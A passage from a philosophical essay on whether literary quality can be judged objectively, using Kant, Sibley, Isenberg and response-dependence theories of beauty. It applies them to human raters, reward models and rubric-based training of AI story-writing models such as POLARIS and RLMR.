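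The claim to everyone's agreement is also unusual. Anyone who has the concept "green" can check whether a meadow is green, but Kant thought that no concept of an object's features settles whether it is beautiful. (The next section covers later arguments for this.) Each judgment of taste is therefore about a single thing that the judge has experienced. "This rose is beautiful" is a judgment of taste, whereas "roses are beautiful" is a generalisation from many such judgments.

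Beautiful things also look designed even when we can't say what for, which Kant called purposiveness without a purpose. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, a cook makes vegetable soup according to an idea of what vegetable soup should be. A nautilus shell, by contrast, seems to be exactly as it is meant to be, although we can't identify any standard it meets (Harbin 2020, *Universality Without Normativity*).

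Kant distinguished free beauty, which we judge without considering what kind of thing the object is supposed to be, from dependent beauty, which takes this into account. Shells and flowers fit the first description better than novels do, since we usually judge a novel as a novel. Kant thought the distinction could settle many disagreements, because one judge may be talking about free beauty and the other about dependent beauty, and both may be right. For example, a reply to a prompt for a horror story might be lovely to read but not frightening, and two raters could disagree about it only because the instructions never said how much weight to give the prompt.

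### Free play

Kant explained the pleasure by what the mind does whenever it perceives something. Imagination gathers what the senses take in, and understanding brings it under concepts. When you see a green square, imagination arranges the colour and the edges according to the concepts "green" and "square". When you see a beautiful object, the two fit together just as well, but no particular concept directs them. Kant called this state free play and held that our pleasure in beauty is pleasure in this harmony.

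It is hard to say what this free play of imagination and understanding is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* mentions commentators who give the example of someone looking at an abstract painting, relating its parts to one another and seeing an order that no concept captures. The example helps, but it is still puzzling how an activity can be orderly without following any particular rule, and Kant's own explanations are largely metaphorical. The Kant scholar Paul Guyer has sorted the many interpretations into three groups. In the first, the mind hasn't yet reached a concept, in the second it plays with several concepts at once, and in the third it finds more unity in the object than any concept requires.

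### Why everyone should feel it

Kant called his main argument a deduction, meaning that it establishes a right to something. It goes roughly like this:

1. People can share knowledge. If you see that a leaf is green, you can expect others to see it too.
2. They could not do this unless imagination and understanding worked together in the same way in everyone.
3. In a pure judgment of taste, the pleasure comes only from the way these two faculties work together, and not from a desire, a sensation such as a smell, or a concept.
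4. So anyone who makes a pure judgment of taste may expect everyone else to take the same pleasure in the same object.

In a footnote, Kant admitted that people can wrongly believe they have met the condition in step 3. That judgment would then be mistaken, but he thought people in general would keep the right to make such judgments.

The argument's weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. If everyone has the same faculties, everyone can presumably experience free play, but it doesn't follow that the same objects set it off. Nearly everyone can laugh, yet people laugh at different jokes. Guyer and others have turned this objection into a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most serious problem for the argument. If free play occurs in all perception, everything is beautiful. If it requires something beyond ordinary perception, our shared ability to perceive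 doesn't show that we all have what else is required.

Kant gave a partial answer. He wrote that imagination and understanding combine in different proportions for different objects, that one proportion suits these two faculties best, and that only feeling can detect it. If the best proportion were the same for everyone, and a given object produced the same proportion in everyone, then everyone would find the same things beautiful. But Kant's deduction doesn't show that both conditions hold. Someone who has read a hundred sonnets and someone who has read none may both understand every word of a new one and still put it together quite differently.

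Theodore Gracyk accepts that, for Kant, people can legitimately find any object beautiful. This saves the argument, but "beautiful" then no longer helps anyone choose between two stories. Henry Allison instead reads the deduction as showing only that claims to everyone's agreement can be legitimate in general, not that any particular one is, which fits Kant's footnote. Anthony Savile and Andrew Chignell think Kant also needed to show that we have the right to claim everyone's agreement in each particular case. For labelling stories they are surely correct, since knowing that some judgments of beauty hold for everyone is little use if we can't tell which.

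Kant also left open whether humans already have a shared sense of beauty, which he called common sense, or whether it is an ideal they have yet to reach. If it is only an ideal, today's disagreements don't refute him, but he gives no reason to expect them to end.

### The antinomy of taste

Kant summed up the difficulty in an antinomy, a pair of claims that seem to contradict each other although there is a good argument for each.

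- Thesis: judgments of taste don't rest on concepts, because if they did, we could settle disagreements about them by proof.
- Antithesis: judgments of taste do rest on concepts, because if they didn't, we couldn't even quarrel about them. A quarrel makes sense only if each side claims that the other ought to agree.

His solution was that "concept" means something different in each. Judgments of taste rest on an indeterminate concept, not a determinate one that would give us features to look for in the object. This indeterminate concept is the idea of something that underlies both the object and the people judging it, but that the senses can't reach. Kant called it the supersensible. We can know nothing about it, so nobody can use it in a proof, but he thought it might still give everyone's judgments a common basis.

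This removes the contradiction, but if the ground truth about beauty lies beyond all possible knowledge, it can't help anyone tell whether one story is more beautiful than another. Kant himself said he could not make the idea any more intelligible. Harbin notes that scholars disagree about whether Kant's theory needs the supersensible, and the theory might work better if it relied only on the faculties people share.

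Kant considered a much simpler view, that a judgment of taste is correct only because many people happen to agree, since they are built alike. Someone who treats votes as the ground truth holds a similar view. Kant rejected it because it makes the beautiful just one kind of pleasant thing. He was right about that consequence, but a defender of votes could accept it and reply that people who claim to speak for everyone have always exaggerated.

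### The young poet and the hundred voices

If the number of people who agree with a judgment doesn't make it correct, it is less clear what other people's opinions are good for. In *The Critique of Judgement*, Kant imagined a young poet who is sure that his poem is beautiful, whatever his friends and the public think. He may change it to win their approval, but he still believes they are wrong. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgment, he gives up his old opinion of his own accord. The poet was wrong at first, but he still had to judge the poem for himself, and Kant called this independence the autonomy of taste.

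Kant also described someone who is unmoved by a building, a view or a poem that a hundred other people praise highly. He may pretend to like it. He may even wonder whether he has seen enough things of that kind, much as someone who sees a wood in the distance, where everyone else sees a town, begins to doubt his eyesight. Other people's reports can prove someone wrong about the town, but Kant thought that their praise for a building could only make him suspect his own judgment and look again, never convince him that it was mistaken.

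That last claim seems too strong, even on Kant's own theory. If pure judgments of taste hold for everyone, then agreement among a hundred careful people with nothing to gain is good evidence that the one who disagrees is mistaken. Kant's position is easier to defend if we separate believing that a building is beautiful from judging it beautiful. The others' agreement might give the person who disagrees an excellent reason to believe the building is beautiful, but he still wouldn't have felt the pleasure that a judgment of taste requires.

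Kant was also cautious about the test of time, calling the agreement of all ages and peoples a weak criterion, hardly enough to make a conclusion probable. He still recommended the classics, because he thought taste needs lasting examples more than any other ability does. He wanted students to learn from them how to judge, not simply copy earlier readers' verdicts.

### A forecast or an ought?

Scholars disagree about what Kant meant when he wrote that we "demand" agreement. Guyer takes the demand to be a prediction that everyone would share our pleasure in a beautiful thing under ideal conditions. Hannah Ginsborg and others object that Kant wrote that people *ought* to agree, and that predicting a response doesn't imply that anyone ought to have it. On Ginsborg's reading, someone who finds a flower beautiful takes their own response to be the one everybody should have, even though they can't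 cite a rule that makes it so. Ginsborg thinks we need the same ability to form ordinary concepts. A child learning to group dogs together would have to feel that the grouping was right before having a rule for what counts as a dog.

Harbin sides with Guyer in denying that the demand is a norm. Kant called it absurd to oblige anyone to enjoy something, and people can't choose to follow a rule that nobody could discover. Harbin thinks Kant was describing how people talk when he wrote about blaming them for bad taste, just as he described, without endorsing it, their habit of treating beauty as a property of things. Harbin also doubts the link with concepts, since someone who could never keep private interests out of their taste might still be good at recognising dogs.

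Harbin is right that nobody has a duty to enjoy a poem. But Kant also wrote that, according to common sense, everyone ought to agree with us, not that they will, which doesn't sound like a report of how other people talk. Some of the dispute comes down to translation. Harbin points out that the deduction itself doesn't use the language of demanding. In the translation Harbin uses, Kant concludes that we can rightly "expect" everyone's pleasure, but in James Creed Meredith's older translation, he concludes that we are warranted in "exacting" it.

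On either reading, a rater who disagrees with all the others may be right. On Guyer's, a company could at least try to check this by approaching the ideal conditions, removing distractions and private interests, and seeing whether the raters converge. Convergence wouldn't settle the question on Ginsborg's reading, because the raters could all converge and still not be responding as they should.

### Kantian raters

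A company that followed Kant would have every rater read the whole story, since a summary or someone else's review can't give them the pleasure they are supposed to judge by. It would also hide other raters' scores from each rater until that rater had decided. The r/WritingPrompts votes don't meet this standard if voters can see how popular a story already is.

The company would exclude anyone with a personal stake, such as the author's friends and rivals. It would also have to be careful about pay, because a bonus for agreeing with the majority would give every rater an interest in the result and encourage them to guess what the others will pick. Harbin stresses that a private interest may affect people's judgment without their knowing it, so asking raters to declare their interests would reveal only some of these interests. An employer can check at least some of the qualifications of Hume's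 judges, but Kant gives no comparable way to certify that a judgment is pure.

Raters could follow Kant's suggestion to think from the standpoint of everyone else. A rater who grew up in a fishing village and loved a story about one could ask whether someone from elsewhere would enjoy it as much. Kant wanted people to compare their judgment with the *possible* judgments of others by setting aside their own peculiarities. This differs from guessing how a vote will go, because the actual voters may share many peculiarities.

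On Kant's theory, a vote count could be evidence of beauty, but no more than that. If ninety out of a hundred independent readers with no stake in the result preferred story A to story B, we would have some reason to think A is more beautiful, though less if they all went to the same sort of school. The theory also fits pairwise comparison rather badly, because it is mainly about calling a single thing beautiful and doesn't explain how to rank two beautiful things.

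### Can a reward model make a judgment of taste?

The young poet refused to take his verdicts from other people, but a reward model trained only on raters' picks gets all of its verdicts that way. Kant called this heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy. The model's score is more like the statement "all tulips are beautiful", which Kant thought people could reach by comparing many judgments. He classed that statement as a claim of the understanding, not a judgment of taste. The score is in effect a forecast of what raters would choose. It can be accurate and useful, but how much we can learn from it about beauty depends on whether the raters were making judgments of taste themselves.

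Dwivedi (2025) holds that Kant's book directly addresses whether a machine can "know beauty", and starts from the requirements of disinterested pleasure, free play and the absence of rules. Kant wrote that beauty exists only for beings that are both rational and animal, though he wasn't writing about computers. Pure spirits, who would have reason but no bodies, couldn't experience it. A language model seems to be in much the same position.

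beim Graben (2024), in *A neural network account to Kant's philosophical aesthetics*, offers a more hopeful comparison, between free play and a generative adversarial network. This is a pair of neural networks in which a generator produces examples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator plays the part of imagination. If the comparison holds, a machine could have something with the structure of free play. It isn't a perfect match, because the discriminator has a definite task, to separate real examples from generated ones, and in free play the understanding has no such target. Kant also required the judge to feel pleasure, and two networks could be arranged in the right way without either of them feeling anything.

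## Whether quality can be written down as rules

Kant wrote that if someone read him a poem he didn't like and then quoted famous critics' rules to prove it was beautiful, he would stop his ears. The French scholar Jean Terrasson had more faith in rules. In 1715 he urged critics to treat literary problems the way Descartes had treated problems in physics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hume took a position between these two, holding that we feel beauty but can discover general rules about what pleases people.

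A company that trains a writing model on the total score from a rubric seems to agree with Terrasson. If the rubric captured quality completely, anyone who could follow instructions could judge the writing, even without good taste.

Among philosophers, generalists think some reasons for praising a work hold for works in general, and particularists deny this. Avci (2022) explains in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments* that the dispute mattered to American philosophers in the twentieth century because it bears on whether criticism has any sound intellectual basis.

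### Beardsley's three merits

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley, a leading generalist, wanted critics to use objective methods that anyone could check, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics*. He thought a work is valuable because it can give people aesthetic experiences through its unity, complexity and intensity. In his view, more of any one of these always makes a work better if the other two don't decrease. Lesser features have no fixed value. A joke in a play is a merit if it makes the next scene more intense, and a fault if it breaks the play's unity.

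This theory can answer some obvious counterexamples. A page that repeats one sentence forty times is very unified but worthless, which Beardsley can explain by its lack of complexity. *Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* (1989) keeps Beardsley's idea that value lies in the capacity to cause aesthetic experience, but denies that only these three features contribute to it.

A longer list wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that "unified" isn't a neutral description. A program can count how many characters from the first chapter return in the last, but it takes a good reader to tell whether the novel is unified. So even if Beardsley is right about what good works have in common, he may not have given us a way to recognise them without taste.

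### Why no description guarantees grace

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the British philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) observed that anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can see that a novel has many characters and is set in a manufacturing town, but that it takes taste to see that the characters never come to life. He used "aesthetic terms" for words that require taste, such as "unified", "vivid", "delicate" and "sentimental". He argued that no list of non-aesthetic features is ever enough to establish that an aesthetic term applies.

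Sibley thought that no list of features such as colour and shape could prove that something is graceful or delicate. "Square", by contrast, has a definition that settles every case. "Intelligent" has only looser conditions. Being good at chess doesn't prove that someone is intelligent, but it can only count in favour, and if someone has enough such abilities, nobody could deny it. If you were told that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, you would still have to look at it to know whether it was delicate. Pale colours and slim shapes are typical of delicate things but equally typical of insipid ones, and a regular metre can make a poem either powerful or monotonous.

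Sibley thought that an object's aesthetic qualities depend on its other features. A drawing is graceful because of its lines, and a good critic can often say which ones. He also allowed that a description of those features can rule out an aesthetic term. For example, a painting that consists of a few bars of pale blue and grey on a fawn background can't be gaudy.

One might reply that if grace depends on lines and colours, some function must take every arrangement of them to the right answer about whether it is graceful. A neural network trained on enough labelled vases might come close to that function. This is a good reply because it shows that a quality can follow a pattern nobody can put into words, but it doesn't give us a substitute for taste. People with taste would have to label the training vases, and if the network called a clumsy vase graceful, engineers would correct the network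 and not their opinion of the vase. Sibley claimed that no description puts the question of whether something is graceful beyond doubt, and the network's output wouldn't either.

### What critics are doing when they give reasons

Critics give many reasons for verdicts they may be unable to prove, and the philosopher Arnold Isenberg tried to explain what those reasons are for. He considered a critic who praises a painting for the wavelike contour that the figures in its foreground form. To prove the painting better, the critic would need the premise that any painting is better for having such a contour, which nobody believes. Isenberg thought the same was true of every purely descriptive reason in criticism. He concluded that critics are giving "directions for perceiving". The viewer follows the contour, begins to see the scattered figures as a single group, and may then like what the critic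 liked.

Sibley himself strongly doubted that descriptions never give us reason to expect to like a work. Two later philosophers tried to supply the missing premise. Stephen Davies restricted it to one type of work, such as Hollywood Westerns or romantic symphonies. John Bender weakened it to a tendency, so that works with a certain feature are usually better for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Davies gives no reason to think his restriction removes every exception. Against Bender, it objects that a critic who calls a film "probably good" sounds like someone who hasn't seen it. This second objection matters little to a company that has to score thousands of stories nobody will read, because a reliable "probably good" is what it needs.

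The encyclopedia also argues that we can only learn such principles from works we have already judged to be good, and that a principle can't be more reliable than the observations behind it. The first claim is right, so taste has to come before the rules. The second seems wrong. One reader's verdict on a story may depend on how tired the reader was, but a pattern across a thousand verdicts averages out much of that effect. A rule drawn from many verdicts could be more accurate than a tired reader's verdict, although it would repeat any mistake that most of the readers shared.

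Mary Mothersill, in *Beauty Restored* (1984), held that there are no laws of taste but that some judgments of taste are true. On Mothersill's view, a work pleases because of its particular character, which only something indistinguishable from it would share. We can know that the last line of a sonnet pleases us without knowing any generalisation about last lines, much as a driver can know that ice caused a skid without knowing any physics.

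One could object that physics explains the skid, so some law presumably explains the pleasure too. Mothersill could accept this, because no one could use a law about words and brains as a rule for judging poems. She would have more trouble explaining how people learn. If only the exact character of each sonnet mattered, reading a hundred sonnets shouldn't make anyone a better judge of the next one, yet it seems to.

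### A comic story about mourning

An additive rubric gives each feature a fixed number of points, whatever else is in the story. Suppose a plain story is worth 0 points. Making it comic would add 1 point, and so would making it about mourning, but doing both would make it worth −1, because the jokes and the grief spoil each other. An additive rubric that scores the first three stories correctly must give the fourth a 2 instead of −1.

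We could instead choose the points that make the total squared error over the four stories as small as possible:

| Story | Actual value | Adding the separate points | Best additive compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Comic only | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mourning only | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both | −1 | 2 | −0.25 |

The compromise deducts half a point for comedy and half a point for mourning, although each improves a plain story. It also ranks the plain story first.

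A conditional criterion that subtracts 3 points whenever a story is both comic and about mourning makes all four values come out right. But William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, in which a family hauls the mother's coffin across Mississippi through a flood and a fire, is often funny, and better for it. So the rubric needs an exception for comedy that arises from the grief itself, and presumably exceptions to that exception. Sixteen features that a story either has or lacks form 120 pairs and 65,535 combinations of one or more, and testing a criterion for any combination requires enough stories that have it.

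The company could instead write "humour that suits the grief". This is short and covers Faulkner, but judging whether the humour suits the grief takes taste. Conditional criteria therefore make the list longer without finishing it, unless they use words like "suits" that leave the difficult part to the judge. Sibley went further and held that we couldn't conclude a thing was graceful even if we knew it had nothing that usually spoils gracefulness.

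An unfinished list can still be useful. If only one story in a hundred is a comic story about mourning, the simple additive rubric is right about the other ninety-nine, which is all that Bender's version of generalism requires. But the exception matters more in training, because a generator rewarded for high totals will move towards the stories that the rubric scores highest, and those are the comic stories about mourning that it gets wrong.

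### Training a model on a rubric

Rubrics can improve a model's writing. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on 1,388 pairs of prompts and stories. The stories came from 100 published anthologies, and another model read each story and wrote a prompt that might have produced it. During training, Qwen wrote five stories for each prompt, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored them against a rubric. Training then made the stories that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Each group also included the human-written story as a sixth example, with a reduced weight.

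The rubric has six merits worth up to 100 points in total, such as character depth and a distinctive voice, and ten faults that can subtract up to 151, such as predictability and stilted dialogue. The judge can also add up to 8 points for an unlisted merit or subtract up to 8 for an unlisted fault. The researchers included these options because they thought no rubric could be exhaustive. One of their examples of an unlisted fault is comedy where the story needed horror. The score is essentially a sum, but cases like the comic story about mourning are left to the judge's discretion.

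OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then scored stories for 180 new prompts with the same rubric. The average rose from 18.5 before training to 52.1 after, while Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times the size, averaged 42.8. The human stories averaged 68.7, and GPT-5.4 gave its own stories an average of 72.4. Training with the rubric but without the human examples raised the average to 49.7, so most of the improvement came from the judge's scores.

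People also preferred the trained model, though by less than those numbers might suggest. Two annotators with experience in copyediting or freelance writing rated 60 pieces without knowing which model had written them. The trained model won 67.5% of its comparisons with the original, counting ties as half a win, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 80%. It won 51.2% against the larger model, which is about even. The annotators' overall scores differed by an average of 1.13 points on a five-point scale. One prompt asked for an extremely scary ghost story. One annotator found an incredible story buried in the result and gave it 4, while the other called it bizarre and not scary and gave it 1. An automatic judge had given it 83 out of 100.

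The rubric's history partly supports the particularists. Rajendhran and colleagues added a penalty for overwrought language only after models trained on the merits had begun to write purple prose. The penalty did little to solve the problem. On a separate 20-point scale for purple prose, where higher is worse, the original model scored 15.5 and the trained one 14.5.

The researchers also tested a model trained only to imitate the human stories. Its output was very bad and scored −60.6 on their rubric, but the official formula of another benchmark, EQ-Bench Longform, ranked it above the original model, 41.9 to 32.2. The formula gives five times the usual weight to avoiding forced metaphors, which are easy to avoid when writing without stylistic ambition. The order reversed when the researchers switched to equal weights. They rejected the official formula because they could already tell that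 the stories were bad, and they replaced it with one that matched their judgment.

### Rules that need no taste

A different project separated the criteria that require taste from those that don't. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, trained several models at the Chinese company Tencent. One reward model learned what people like from 200,000 human comparisons, and a second model checked whether each output obeyed explicit constraints, such as a word limit. For Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers compared four ways to use these signals. Claude 4 Sonnet scored writing quality out of 10, and a benchmark called ComplexBench measured how well the model followed complex instructions:

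| Training signal | Writing quality | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.8% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.9% |
| Human preferences only | 7.05 | 68.4% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% |
| Conditional penalty | 7.93 | 79.0% |

The conditional penalty depends on the other outputs in the group. Suppose three outputs have quality scores of 8, 8 and 3, and the second breaks the word limit. A penalty of 4 lowers its score to 4, one point below the group's new average of 5, so training makes it less likely however well written it is. Conditional criteria beat a fixed sum here, but part of the gain came from also discarding groups of outputs from which the model could learn little. Without this filtering, the conditional penalty scored 7.34 for quality, only slightly better than the average of the two signals.

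Training on constraints alone made the writing worse, but Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, got better results with broader requirements. They trained a reward model to prefer a response written for a full prompt over one written for the same prompt with some requirements deleted, so no one had to judge which response was better. Training with this reward model raised five models' scores on WritingBench, the benchmark Liao and colleagues used for quality, by 1.3 to 7.4 points out of 100. The requirements covered content and style as well as format and length, which may explain the difference. However, WritingBench scores each output on criteria written for its prompt, so it rewards doing what the prompt asked, which even a dull story can do.

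### Where the taste comes from

POLARIS improved a model's stories with a written rubric, but this doesn't refute Sibley. He denied only that *non-aesthetic* features could be enough to establish that an aesthetic term applies, and the rubric is full of aesthetic terms. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, has to assess whether characters are "vivid", whether an ending is "earned" and whether the prose is "overwrought". Such words both describe and evaluate. *Normativity and Thick Aesthetic Concepts* (2016) explains that, for Sibley, someone who learns to use a word like "garish" learns to pick out a property and to express disapproval of it at the same time. Gemini was trained on an enormous amount of writing that uses these words, so when it applies "vivid imagery" to a story, it may be supplying taste that the rubric leaves out.

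The rubric even includes an instruction not to apply it mechanically: "Do not mark something as a problem merely because it appears." If a choice seems purposeful and works in context, the judge should treat it as craft. This is close to Sibley's point about regular metre.

The wording of a rubric still affects how much judges agree. Rajendhran and colleagues compared a rubric that described what each range of scores meant with one that only named its criteria. Agreement among three model judges was 0.81 with the descriptions and 0.64 without them, where 1 is perfect. This fits Isenberg's account well, since the descriptions tell judges what to look for. But more words don't always help. LitBench found that its judges of fiction became less accurate when they learned from written reasoning as well as verdicts.

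One could measure how much of the improvement came from the rubric by repeating the training with the same judge and a single instruction to score how good each story is. If the stories turned out equally good, the criteria would have added little to the judge's taste. Refuting Sibley would instead require a rubric that worked even when a judge with no taste applied it. The constraints-only training by Liao and colleagues comes closest to this. The writing got worse, but this is a weak test because the constraints weren't designed to capture quality.

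Such a rubric is hard to imagine even for a single fault. A program can count the similes in a story, but under the POLARIS rubric the judge scores excessive figurative language by how tiring it is to read, not by counting bad lines. The suggested test is whether the judge wants to skim to get away from the comparisons.

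## Whether beauty is like colour: quality as a power to produce responses

The POLARIS rubric's test for excessive figurative language identifies a fault by its effect on a reader. Many philosophers think beauty also consists in an effect on people, and they often compare it to colour. On a common view, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Its colour then depends on human responses, but someone who sees the tomato under a yellow street lamp can still be wrong about its colour.

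A property is response-dependent if things have it because of the responses they produce in, or merit from, certain people. If beauty is response-dependent, it depends on people's feelings, as Hume thought, but one person's feelings can still be misleading. In *Is Beauty Subjective*, Shelley suggests that the right question may be how beauty can be both subjective and objective. Response-dependence is the most popular answer.

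### Whose response, and when?

The basic theory is a schema with blanks to fill in:

x is beautiful if and only if x is disposed to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.

"Disposed" means that x would produce the response if the conditions held. A novel can be beautiful even if nobody ever reads it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Sedivy's *Aesthetic Properties* gives a fuller version by the philosopher Alan Goldman, who adds that the object must produce the response because of its more basic properties, such as its lines and colours. This requirement excludes a painting that pleases everyone only because the gallery serves champagne.

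Most of the disagreement is about whose responses count (S) and under what conditions (C). A horror story might have a twist that frightens most people but that experienced horror readers see coming. On an audience theory, S is the general public and C is an ordinary evening's reading, so the story is good horror. On an expert theory, S is people who have read hundreds of horror stories, so the story isn't good. On an ideal-judge theory, S is Hume's true judges and C is a careful second reading.

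People who think quality doesn't depend on responses can treat a disagreement between readers as a question about whose experience is accurate. Van der Berg points out in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics* that response-dependence raises the harder question of whose experience determines the facts. At one extreme, each person sets their own standard at each moment, so nobody can be mistaken. At the other, Hume's judges set one standard for everybody. Mohan Matthen takes a position in between. He thinks people learn from their culture how to enjoy its art, so the standard for a work comes from the culture whose artistic practices it belongs to.

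The response R is usually some kind of pleasure, but it doesn't have to be. King's *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory* discusses using preference instead, but this would explain only what makes one thing more beautiful than another, not what makes anything beautiful. A reward model fitted to pairwise picks has the same limitation, since its scores have no meaningful zero point. King proposes appreciation, a favourable attitude that needn't feel pleasant.

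### If everyone's taste changed

Suppose a virus altered everyone's brain so that car alarms gave people more pleasure than Schubert's sonatas. If beauty is a power to please people, whether car alarms would then be beautiful depends on whether "people" means people as they are today or whoever is alive at the time.

If S varies, the alarms have become beautiful. If S is fixed to people with the responses they have now, the alarms are as ugly as ever and people have lost the ability to notice. Colour raises the same question. If the virus made ripe tomatoes look green to everyone, we could say either that tomatoes had turned green or that they were still red but no longer looked it.

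Fixing S has the advantage that nobody could improve all the world's bad novels at once by damaging the readers. But it's hard to see why the people of 2026 should have this authority. If the people of 2126 fix S to themselves, they will mean something different by "beautiful", and they won't even be contradicting us when they praise a car alarm. (The next section discusses whether truth about taste is relative to a judge.)

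Taste cannot improve whether S, the group whose responses determine what is beautiful, varies over time or is fixed as people like us. If S varies, each generation is right about beauty in its own time. If S is fixed, future readers who respond differently from us are wrong, even if they have learned to notice more. This is a good reason to add requirements such as long practice and close attention to C, the conditions under which responses count, so that people improve their taste by getting closer to those conditions.

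The choice also affects how long ratings stay useful. If S is fixed to the people of 2026, ratings from 2026 never go out of date. If S varies, a company has to keep collecting new ratings, and its writing model could make its stories count as better by changing what readers enjoy.

### From red to beautiful

King sets out the comparison with colour as a series of steps that look small:

1. A thing is red if it is disposed to look red under normal conditions.
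2. A thing is bitter if it is disposed to taste bitter under normal conditions.
3. A dish is delicious if it is disposed to give people pleasure in eating it under normal conditions.
4. A painting is beautiful if it is disposed to give people a certain kind of pleasure in looking at it under normal conditions.

The theory that red is a power to produce certain responses seems to extend easily to bitterness. It may take practice to tell that a wine is light, or that Coca-Cola tastes more metallic from a can than from a bottle, but the theory is no less plausible for such flavours. We can describe the right conditions for tasting in neutral terms, such as that the taster hasn't just brushed their teeth or eaten grapefruit.

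King sees a problem for the theory when we move from calling food bitter to calling it delicious. A working tongue doesn't seem to be enough to tell whether a dish is delicious, and we want to add that the taster should be discerning. For a sublime landscape, we want an observer who is perceptive, sensitive and reflective. These words evaluate people as well as describing them, so the theory explains one kind of value by relying on another.

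Many normal people in normal conditions could be wrong about which dishes are delicious, but it would be very surprising if they were wrong about which are bitter. Disagreement over whether a dress in a photograph was blue and black or white and gold disturbed many people, but hardly anyone is disturbed to learn that a friend dislikes olives. People also justify their verdicts on paintings with reasons, whereas we can explain what causes a tomato to look red to us but don't have to justify it.

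"Sensitive" can be put in neutral terms too, since whether a reader found fifteen of the twenty faults planted in a set of stories is a matter of fact. But to justify consulting readers who find fifteen faults rather than readers who forgive them, we have to say that the fault-finders are better judges, and this is an evaluation.

### Producing a response and deserving it

The schema therefore has two versions. In a dispositional theory, we can state S and C without evaluative words, and beauty is simply the tendency to produce the response in those subjects. In a fittingness theory, a thing is beautiful if it merits the response. For example, if everyone in an office laughs at the boss's jokes, the jokes reliably produce laughter but may not merit it.

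King counts a theory of ideal judges as dispositional if it describes the judges in neutral terms, and as a fittingness theory if it describes them as sensitive or sensible. Hume's theory could be either, depending on how one reads his five marks of a true judge.

A drawback of a dispositional theory is that once we have chosen the subjects and conditions, those subjects can't be wrong as a group. If we choose normal people under normal conditions, whatever they enjoy under those conditions is good. King imagines an artwork that people appreciate because it flatters them. The theory implies that the work is good. This is false if the work is bad, and even if the work is good, the theory gives the wrong explanation, since more flattery wouldn't make it better.

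A defender could add to C the condition that nobody is responding to flattery. They would then need to exclude nostalgia for childhood, and perhaps pride in having finished a long book. This might produce a satisfactory list, but we would be choosing the exclusions because we already thought such pleasures shouldn't count.

On a fittingness theory, we can say straight away that the flattering work doesn't merit appreciation, but the theory leaves fittingness unexplained. King argues that if fittingness consists of facts about how people respond, the theory turns back into a dispositional one. If it doesn't, there are facts about what merits which response that no study of human psychology could reveal. Many people were attracted to response-dependence because it seemed to avoid such mysterious facts.

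In *On Liking Aesthetic Value*, Gorodeisky (2019) uses *The Tale of Genji* to show how far merit can be from popularity. This eleventh-century Japanese novel was written in the language of the imperial court, which historians say was unreadable within about a century. Gorodeisky thinks the novel may still merit everyone's pleasure, even if nobody can fully enjoy it without learning that language and most people have good reasons not to spend years doing so. A dispositional theory can agree only if C includes knowing the language. That condition seems reasonable, but a company that tested the original text on ordinary readers would find that it pleased almost nobody.

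### Good because we enjoy it, or enjoyable because it is good?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. A similar question divides philosophers of art. Aesthetic hedonists hold that works have aesthetic value because they give pleasure. Their opponents think we enjoy works because they are good.

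Susan Wolf, one of these opponents, compares George Eliot's *Middlemarch* with *The Da Vinci Code*. Most people apparently enjoy the thriller more, but Wolf takes it as a fact that *Middlemarch* is the better novel. Hedonists can reply with a qualification from Beardsley, who measured a work's value by the pleasure it can give when "correctly and completely experienced". On this view, they can say that readers who fully understood both books would enjoy *Middlemarch* more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opponents then ask why these readers would enjoy it more. Presumably they would notice its better prose and subtler characters, which looks very much like noticing that it is a better book.

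The hedonist can say that the prose and characters make the book better only because they give informed readers more pleasure. This view is consistent, but it doesn't seem to describe what happens when someone comes to understand a work. For example, the philosopher David Davies says that learning more about a Turner painting may change how he experiences it, but he thinks this is because he has become aware of a value the picture already had.

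Beardsley's qualification also creates a problem. Suppose a careless reader gets 8 units of pleasure from *The Da Vinci Code* and would get only 5 after reading it properly. The qualification puts the book's value at 5. But if pleasure gives us our reason to read, the reader has a reason to stay careless. Shelley concludes that hedonists can explain why a mistaken verdict is mistaken, or why pleasure matters, but not both.

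Michael Watkins and Shelley (2012) attacked response-dependence about aesthetic value more generally. One of their arguments, which van der Berg connects with Shelley's other work, imagines a drug that gives you exactly the experience of a great painting. If only the experience matters, you have as much reason to take the drug as to visit the museum. Hedonists usually reply that the painting is an essential part of the experience, so no drug could provide it. Shelley objects that they are then explaining the painting's value by the experience's value, and the experience's value by the painting's. This objection isn't decisive, because a hedonist could require the experience to include the painting without requiring it to include the painting's value. But the hedonist would still have to explain why contact with the real painting matters if it adds no pleasure.

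Fittingness theories face Socrates' question too. It seems more natural to say that a novel merits appreciation because it is good than the reverse. King reports one reply, that the novel's plot and prose explain both why it is good and why appreciation is fitting. This is plausible, but it means that fittingness no longer explains what makes the novel good.

Gorodeisky accepts the natural order, holding that good works merit pleasure because they are good. On this view, meriting pleasure still distinguishes aesthetic value from, say, financial value. Gorodeisky admits that the account is circular, since it explains value and pleasure partly in terms of each other, but answers that we can still learn something about both from it. That may be true, but it won't help anyone decide which of two stories is better.

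### Painful, unloved and insightful works

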